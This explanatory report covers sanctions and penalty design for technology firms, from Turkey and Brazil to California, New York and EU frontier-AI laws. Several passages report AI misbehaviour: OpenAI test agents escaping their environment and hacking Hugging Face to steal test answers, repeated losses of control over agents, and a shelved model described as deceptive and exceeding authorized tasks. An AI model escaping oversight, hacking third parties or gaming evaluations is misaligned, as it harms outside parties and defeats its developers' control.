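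Escalating from fines to heavier sanctions depends on regulators checking firms repeatedly. Even a plant with a clean record had about an 8.5% chance of an inspection each quarter, or roughly 30% a year. Few technology firms outside the largest platforms are checked nearly that often, and without repeated checks a regulator can't tell a repeat offender from a one-time offender.

### Combined sanctions and escalation

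Studies of actual corporate offending offer weaker support. Simpson and colleagues' review for the Campbell Collaboration found a consistent effect only for combined measures. Of the 25 average effects they calculated across all the legal measures they covered, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant.

The results for inspections and other regulatory policies conflict. Eight estimates that compared groups of companies showed a strong deterrent effect, averaging 0.87 standard deviations. Eighteen estimates based on correlations averaged −0.061, which would mean slightly more offending but is not distinguishable from zero.

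Combined measures deterred both financial and environmental offences, and they worked for individuals as well as companies. But the effect was small: judging by the average correlation for companies, differences in these measures would account for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

Simpson and colleagues see a link between combined measures and Braithwaite's pyramid, but say there are too few studies to test it thoroughly. The link is loose because combined measures need not escalate. A company that gets an inspection, a warning and a fine in the same month has faced several measures but no rising threat. The averages for combined measures also come entirely from studies of a single point in time, which can't show whether a company began to comply as the sanctions got heavier.

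### Turkey's five steps against social networks

Turkey wrote its escalation into law. From October 2020, foreign social networks with more than a million daily visits from Turkey had to appoint a local representative to handle official requests and complaints. Gün + Partners' *Amendments to the Law No. 5651 Concerning Social Media* (2020) sets out what would happen to a network that refused:

1. Thirty days after a formal notice, a fine of 10 million lira.
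2. Thirty days later, a fine of 30 million lira.
3. If it still refused, a ban on Turkish taxpayers buying advertising from it.
4. Three months later, a court could halve the bandwidth for its traffic in Turkey.
5. Thirty days after that, a court could cut the bandwidth by 90%.

If the network appointed a representative, the ban and any court decisions would lapse and it would owe only a quarter of the fines. After the second fine, complying would reduce what it owed from 40 million lira to 10 million.

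Turkey imposed the fines in November and December 2020, and they totaled $5.43 million per platform, according to TRT World's *Ads on Twitter, Pinterest and Periscope now banned in Turkey* (2021). That is about half an hour of Facebook's 2020 revenue. YouTube announced in December that it would appoint a representative. Facebook made the same announcement on January 18, 2021, a day before the advertising bans took effect. bne IntelliNews' *Twitter to appoint Turkey representative to comply with stringent social media law* lists TikTok and Dailymotion among the others that agreed before the bans.

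Global Voices' *Turkey reins in social media* (2021) concludes that "the fines worked", but the platforms also knew that an advertising ban would follow, threatening the business that Facebook and YouTube depend on. For a company that considered only the fines, holding out after the second one would have cost only the discount, worth about $4 million. The timing of Facebook's announcement suggests that the approaching ban mattered more than the fines it had already received, although one announcement can't prove that.

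The ban also avoided having to collect money from a foreign company. It applied to advertisers in Turkey, whom the government could easily reach, and barred them from signing new contracts or transferring money for advertising. Gün + Partners' *Advertising Bans on Social Network Providers in Turkey and Next Steps* describes Turkish businesses as hesitant to start new projects with the banned networks and unsure whether their existing agreements were still valid.

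The ban covered Twitter, its video service Periscope, and Pinterest. Twitter held out for two months, then announced on March 19 that it would set up a legal entity in Turkey. AP reported that the company promised to keep defending open public conversation. The first bandwidth cut was due in April, and TRT World's *Twitter to establish legal entity in Turkey* (2021) reports that a deputy minister welcomed Twitter's decision to comply before any slowdown.

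Twitter probably had more to lose by complying. In ARTICLE 19's *Turkey: Twitter becomes latest company to comply with repressive social media law*, Yaman Akdeniz of the Turkish Freedom of Expression Association called Twitter the authorities' main target. The order in which the companies complied therefore resembles the pollution model, in which the plants with the most expensive repairs wait for heavier sanctions. It could also reflect how much each company earned in Turkey.

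### Brazil blocks X

Brazil moved to its heaviest sanctions much faster. In 2024 its Supreme Court ordered X to remove certain users, as part of investigations into online disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused. On August 17, a day after the court rejected an appeal by X in a similar case, the company announced it would close its Brazilian office.

The closure threatened to put X out of the court's reach, as 4chan is out of Ofcom's reach. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversaw the case, froze the Brazilian bank accounts of both X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, on August 29. He ordered a national block on X the next day.

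In September the court took R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to cover fines for disobeying its orders and withdrawing X's legal representatives, as JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports. About 60% of the money came from Starlink, according to figures in Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes*. Moraes had held the two companies jointly liable because they had the same owner.

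The block continued after the seizure. By the end of September X had removed the accounts and named a representative, but it still had to prove it had paid its fines, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). On October 4 the company reported paying R$28.6 million (about $5.2 million), but it had sent the money to the wrong bank account. JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reports that Moraes kept the block in place until the money reached the right one. He lifted the block on October 8, after about 40 days.

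The fines alone hadn't persuaded X to obey the court while it could still operate in Brazil. Once the block had cut it off from one of its biggest markets, X met the court's demands within weeks and hurried to pay. The block secured payment as well as compliance because X couldn't return without settling its debt. A similar block would be much less useful against 4chan, which has said it accepts the risk of losing its British visitors.

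The court had also put pressure on Musk by showing that it would take money from Starlink, another of his companies, which had Brazilian customers to protect. One case isn't enough to separate the two effects, but the timing fits the block better than the fines, which had been accumulating before August 30.

### Whether the orders were just

A firm can comply with an unjust order as readily as with a just one, and doing so may harm its users. A study that measured only compliance would count Turkey and Brazil as successes, whether or not the orders there were just.

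ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argued that the platforms had made themselves instruments of state censorship. Once they had an office in Turkey, the government could more easily make them remove posts under repressive laws. The platforms would have little chance of challenging the orders because the courts weren't independent. The same law required them to store Turkish users' data in the country, which could expose journalists and opposition politicians to surveillance. Turkey already accounted for 10% of the removal requests Twitter received from governments worldwide in the first half of 2020.

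A government can reply that it was asking for very little, since any country may want a foreign company doing business there to have someone who can receive court papers. Turkey said it had modeled its law on Germany's, and the law let officials remove particular posts instead of blocking whole sites, as they had before.

Moraes (2024) expands on this reply in his vote to uphold the block on X. Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a local representative so that they can't escape the rules their competitors follow. X could have appealed orders it disagreed with, but it had no right to ignore them. He writes that freedom of expression comes with responsibility and does not protect illegal activity.

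The reply is convincing about the duty to appoint a representative, but less so about the orders the representative must then carry out, because it depends on a fair court hearing any objection. ARTICLE 19's main doubt about Turkey was whether objections would get such a hearing. Brazil had a functioning appeal process, but the criticism of Moraes went beyond Musk's insults. Global Voices quotes Sam Cowie, a journalist based in Brazil, who did not see the block as a free-speech issue but thought Moraes could credibly be accused of overreach in some cases. It also cites a report that the suspension grew out of an investigation into a data leak that affected Moraes, among others.

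Even when an order is justified, the way it is enforced can harm users too much. Gün + Partners warned that slowing a network's traffic would violate its users' rights to communicate and express themselves. In Brazil, millions of people who had broken no law lost access to X, which was blocked during the local elections and for two days afterward.

### Stopping a transaction instead of charging for it

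A fined firm can choose to pay and continue as before, but blocking its service stops it from earning money in the country. The regulator therefore doesn't have to work out how much the firm earns or set a fine large enough to exceed it. A block also takes more from firms that do more business in the country.

New York City's Local Law 18 applies this idea to short-term rentals. It requires hosts to register with the city and bars booking platforms from processing a stay unless they have verified the registration. An unregistered host can still list an apartment elsewhere.

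A hypothetical platform earns $60 from each unlawful booking and faces a $1,000 fine if the city notices. If the city finds 3% of these bookings, the expected fine is $30 per booking, and the platform still makes an average of $30 on each. If the platform's software rejects every booking without a valid registration number, the platform earns nothing from unregistered hosts, and the city doesn't need to find them one by one.

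The city still needs inspections and penalties to make sure that platforms run the check, but it can direct them at a few large companies with electronic records instead of thousands of hosts. The hiring-algorithm law has no comparable checkpoint, because an employer can use an unaudited tool without another company's approval.

People can also switch to transactions the rule doesn't cover. Local Law 18 applies to stays of fewer than 30 days, so a host can avoid it by offering longer ones. A drop in short-term listings would then overstate how many apartments had returned to ordinary residents, since some might be housing visitors for a month at a time.

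Mistakes are also harder to reverse. A court can order a refund if a regulator wrongly fines a firm, but a firm that is wrongly blocked may lose customers who never come back, and its customers lose the service while the block lasts. A regulator that takes this risk seriously will hesitate to impose a block, which gives firms some reason to doubt the threat.

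## Penalties that frontier AI developers face now

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and can fine those that break it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025. The EU's maximum is about 11 days of a company's revenue. No regulator is known to have fined a developer under any of the three laws. California sued OpenAI under older, more general laws in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked another company.

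### The duties and the maximum fines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face its fines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the idea behind the law, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then verify their claims.

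A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. It must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

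The state can seek a penalty if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the amount depends on the severity of the violation and that only the Attorney General can recover it, through a civil lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but starts later. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident and that private citizens will have no right to sue. A new office in the state's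 Department of Financial Services will be able to write more detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that this office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General others. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

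The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine companies under these rules until August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, The Next Web reports.

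| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces fines | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Document the model and its training data; manage systemic risks if the model is among the most capable |
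| Who enforces | Attorney General, by suing | Attorney General, by suing, and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When fines start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

The EU's AI Act is vague about recurring fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, with text as of July 27, 2026, mentions a periodic penalty payment only once, in a sentence about what the Commission should consider when it sets the amount. The article doesn't specify a daily rate or when the Commission may impose such a payment, whereas the Digital Markets Act specifies both. The Commission can also fine a developer, under the same 3% cap, for refusing to hand over documents, give access to its model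 or take a measure the Commission has requested. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but not Article 101.

### What one violation could cost OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, or about $1.5 million an hour. Its revenue has grown since, so it now takes even less time to earn the amount of a fixed fine. For companies large enough for the percentage to apply, the EU caps fines at 3% of the previous year's turnover, or about 11 days' revenue.

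A fine can also be compared with the sales a developer would lose by delaying a release. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue 10% above its 2025 level, each week's delay would cost the company $25 million in sales.

| Maximum fine for one violation | Amount for OpenAI | Time to earn it at 2025 revenue | Release delay that costs as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 40 minutes | 7 hours |
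| New York, first violation | $1 million | 40 minutes | 7 hours |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| European Union | $390 million | 11 days | Nearly 16 weeks |

The 10% figure is invented, and the cost of a delay could be much lower, because some customers would buy the model a week later anyway and only part of the lost revenue would have been profit. But even if the new model raised revenue by only 1%, a week's delay would cost $2.5 million in sales, more than California's maximum penalty for one violation.

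If OpenAI's framework required another week of tests and the company skipped them, it would gain $25 million under the first assumption. Even if California were certain to find out and charge the maximum, OpenAI would still gain $24 million. If skipping the tests also broke the EU's rules, the maximum fine of $390 million would make it unprofitable once the company saw more than a 6.4% chance of paying. But the Commission may charge far less. Meta's Irish fine over advertising was about an eleventh of what the law allowed. At that rate, OpenAI would owe about $35 million, and skipping the tests would be unprofitable only if the company saw more than a 70% chance of paying.

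California's total also depends on how a court counts violations. New York City's hiring law makes each day a separate violation, but SB 53 has no such rule, and no court has had to decide how to count violations under it. A developer that published a required report 90 days late might owe up to $1 million if a court counted one violation, or up to $90 million if the Attorney General persuaded the court to count each day separately.

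The fixed amounts are a larger share of revenue for smaller developers. California's $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million. The EU's €15 million alternative matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is the larger figure. A startup with turnover of €50 million could in principle face a fine of 30% of its turnover.

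The state penalties were originally much larger. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model with $500 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, started with a maximum of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's penalties also fell, from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

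### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack lasted around two and a half days.

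In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a critical safety incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, three of the law's four categories of incident plainly didn't apply. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The institute thinks the attack may have met some of these conditions, but that it is much less clear whether the attack met all of them.

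Before passing the law, the legislature narrowed its definition of an incident so that certain categories count only if they result in harm, according to the California State Assembly. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the broader bill.

A larger fine wouldn't have helped here, because OpenAI wasn't breaking the reporting rule. A stricter rule alone couldn't have produced a prompt report either, because OpenAI noticed the incident too late. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in without help several days before OpenAI realized that its own tests were the source. To give a company a reason to watch its agents more closely, the state would have to penalize the failure to notice such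 incidents, perhaps by treating poor monitoring as a breach of the company's published framework.

OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of the incidents triggered California's law, SB 53, so the threat of a fine for not reporting can't explain the disclosures. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. The request may have been sincere, but a stricter law would also have bound OpenAI's competitors and might have helped repair the company's reputation.

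### Alleged breaches without a fine

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to keep such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

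The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A developer can choose ambiguous wording, and the state then has to prove in court that the company broke its own promise. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires very little, since a company can pick its own safety plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

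In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over its Astra models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so. This allegation should be easier to settle than the first because anyone can check whether the assessments were published. Neither allegation is known to have led to a penalty.

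A watchdog found both alleged breaches by comparing the company's promises with what it had published. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had predicted that enforcement would work this way. It argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Only a handful of companies meet the revenue threshold, so outsiders can watch each of them far more closely than anyone watches New York's employers, though they can see only what the companies publish.

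For four months, the European Commission has had the power under the EU AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose models, and it has announced no fines. It is too soon to judge the Commission's enforcement, given how long European cases against Meta and Microsoft took. New York can't penalize frontier developers until January.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That week, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the state was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Fifteen states had also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding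 Transparency From OpenAI*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

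OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards since July.

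Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Both remedies could cost the company far more than $1 million. An order to give up profits would also solve a recurring problem in the cases against Meta and Apple, where the fines bore little relation to what the firms had gained. If a court takes the gain, the firm can't keep a surplus after paying. The court would have to work out how much OpenAI earned by testing models too loosely, which may be very difficult.

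Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, while the company says it has engaged constructively. The European Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its turnover for refusing to cooperate. California included its complaint about the subpoenas in a larger lawsuit.

Other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. At least eight had already sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, according to Boone. Florida's suit, filed in June, names chief executive Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. That rate is a hundredth of California's under SB 53, but the number of violations could be far greater. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. The definition of a violation can therefore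 matter more than the rate, as it can under California's data broker law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

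The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing failure counted separately. Any recurring fine on Anthropic or OpenAI from this inquiry is therefore probably a long way off. In the meantime, both companies have to pay lawyers and produce documents, and their executives may have to testify.

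### What developers publish and what they do

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many frontier developers meet each duty under these laws. California's first official figures are due from January 1, 2027, when Cal OES must start producing annual reports on critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Those reports will combine and anonymize the information, so readers won't be able to tell which companies filed.

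The Hugging Face case also suggests that the number of incident reports will be a poor measure of safety. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and even the most serious known case fell below the state's threshold. A developer could therefore have dozens of dangerous incidents and legally report none of them. A developer could also report more incidents because it monitors its models carefully.

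Safety frameworks are easier to check because companies must publish them, but publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. The first Midas allegation concerned whether OpenAI had done what its framework required. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, recently warned that many of them are quietly weakening their safety commitments, according to KQED. A company that weakens its framework before releasing a model may stay within the law while taking more risk. Even perfect compliance would therefore not be enough to show that companies had behaved better, because they might have promised less.

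The duty to send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use comes closest to addressing the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, since those agents were running inside OpenAI. But the public can't see whether a company has sent the state a summary, which makes this duty another case of null compliance.

A separate California law, which requires companies to disclose information about the data they use to train generative AI, has met more direct resistance. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it days before it took effect in January 2026. xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets and that forcing it to reveal them is unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If a disclosure would help competitors, a company could lose much more by disclosing than by paying a modest fine, as could New York employers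 with unfavorable audits. The EU also requires a public summary of training data and sets a far larger fine for violations, but there seems to be no reliable data on how many providers have published one or how informative the summaries are.

Even an expert with unusual access can find a developer's safety claims hard to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

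Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

This makes it difficult to penalize false statements about safety. Anthropic may have reached the right conclusion from inadequate evidence, and it is unclear how a court would treat that. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly. If specialists can't tell how large the risk is, the state will struggle to prove that a company's estimate was unreasonable. It should be much easier to prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

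Developers' conduct may become harder to check as they use AI to supervise AI, because an inspector would have to assess the monitoring system as well as the model. Evaluation groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

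### Costly decisions that no fine explains

Frontier developers sometimes accept costs much larger than these fines. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place.

The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

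If OpenAI lost four weeks of the new model's sales, and that model would have raised the company's revenue by 10%, the decision cost it about $100 million, 100 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The real cost was probably lower, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the shelved version may have been only a modest improvement. Still, a company that cared only about the SB 53 fine would have had little reason to wait.

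OpenAI had reasons besides the fine not to release the model. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have driven away business customers. California had been investigating the company since August, and lawyers preparing for a lawsuit would probably not have wanted OpenAI to release a model that had just failed the company's own tests. Legal pressure may therefore have influenced OpenAI even though the fine was trivial, and SB 53 might have added to that pressure by requiring the company to follow its published framework. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and OpenAI may have paid close attention to safety that autumn because so many people were watching.

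Anthropic has shown that a frontier developer can also resist a very heavy sanction. It asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut it out of defense work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. An appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in September 2026, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

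Another federal court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic is not known to have given up either of the restrictions it wanted. The Pentagon had less leverage over Anthropic than Brazil had over X, because Anthropic has many other customers and, by giving in, might have lost the trust of some of them and of its own staff.

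The dispute could still influence other developers. The government imposed this sanction because Anthropic insisted on limits to the use of its model, and the appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer with large defense contracts could lose far more by insisting on similar limits than California could fine it for breaking its own safety framework.

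## Designing penalties for AI developers and deployers

Thousands of organizations are deployers, meaning they use AI systems in their own decisions or services. Many are small, and some don't know the law. Frontier developers are few and rich, employ lawyers who track every new rule, and can gain millions of dollars by releasing a model sooner. Moderate fines would probably deter most deployers if a regulator checked them regularly. For frontier developers, lawmakers also need larger penalties and some way to step in before harm occurs.

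### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Deployers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator's letter often ends a breach the firm didn't know about | Applies to many | Rarely applies, because they know the rules |
| Software can check many firms cheaply | Applies to published documents, but not to how a recruiter uses a score | Applies to published documents, but not to tests inside the company |
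| Large firms meet deadlines with token changes | Less likely, because a small firm gains little from a long dispute | Applies, especially where a duty is vague |
| Firms appeal large fines for years | Less likely | Likely |
| Heavier treatment of repeat offenders works if the regulator returns | Hard to arrange for thousands of firms | Easier, because a regulator can watch a handful continuously |

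Website owners' responses to fines are an imperfect guide to how AI deployers would respond, because an official can't check how an employer uses a hiring tool just by loading a web page.

Meta and Apple are a better guide to frontier developers, but the timing of the gain differs. Meta gained from its advertising practices every day, so an order could stop the gain. A developer that skips a safety test to release a model early gets most of its gain at once, and an order that arrives months later can't reverse it.

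### How large a daily fine has to be

To deter a firm, the daily fine must exceed its daily gain divided by the detection probability. With the earlier gain of $20,000 and a probability of 0.1, the fine must exceed $200,000 a day. If the regulator raises the probability to 0.5, the fine only has to exceed $40,000 a day. When inspectors can reconstruct a year of past use from a firm's records, inspecting a tenth of firms each year gives a probability of about 0.1. With 5,000 deployers, raising the probability to 0.5 would take 2,500 inspections a year instead of 500.

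Inspections cost money, but very high fines also have a drawback, because officials may be unwilling to impose them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that even good governance only reduces risk, so regulators struggle to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. If the regulator imposed the $200,000 fine in only one in five of the cases it found, the effective probability of a fine would fall to 0.02, and the fine would have to exceed $1 million a day to deter violations.

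Two bills in the US Congress would impose daily fines on frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers that refuse to take part in federal testing at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cap fines for most breaches at $1 million per violation per day (Office of Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

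In the earlier example, OpenAI gained $25 million by skipping a week of tests. If a court treated the early release as a breach lasting one day, the company would owe $1 million under the FRONTIER Act. If the court counted every day until OpenAI ran the missing tests, the fine would exceed the gain after 25 days. A daily fine therefore needs both a rate and a rule for when a breach ends.

### Why the rule fails for catastrophes

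The calculation assumes that the firm can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. Skipping the precaution saves it $30 million on average, and no fine for the accident can change that, even if detection is certain.

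Payment can't bring back people who have died. A developer that skips a precaution will usually cause no harm, so neither the company nor the regulator is likely to learn from experience that the risk was too high.

A legislature can avoid part of this problem by fining developers for omitting a precaution instead of for causing an accident. If the regulator detects half of all such omissions, a fine above $100 million makes the $50 million precaution worthwhile. This developer could afford the fine, and the regulator could impose it before an accident killed anyone. But the regulator has to know in advance which precautions matter, and for new AI systems it may not.

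### Making breaches visible

Violations are more likely to be detected if, first of all, firms have duties that outsiders can check. For hiring tools, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers publish audits at a standard web address, in a format software can read, with the tool's version number and the date of first use. They couldn't find that date in 86% of New York's audits. *Null Compliance* suggests covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

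A document can be easy to check and still reveal very little, so Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them feed a system their own inputs and record the outputs. For example, an auditor could submit the same résumé under different names without seeing the company's code or training data. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. An auditor checking whether OpenAI monitors its agents would need more than black-box access.

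Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the law's presumption determines who must produce the evidence. If the law presumes that a tool is fair and allows a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a fair one, an auditor who tests 1,000 fair tools will flag about 50 of them. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence, so the regulator should test a flagged tool again before fining anyone.

A legislature could also require firms that claim to be exempt from the law to declare the exemption. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for hiring tools, though it would address null compliance, in which outsiders can infer nothing from a firm's silence. Many firms with no other duty under the law would have to file a form, but it could be a single page naming the software and the reason for the exemption. The regulator could compare these forms with vendors' customer lists. An employer that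 appeared on a list but had declared nothing would then be in breach, however much weight it gave the software's score.

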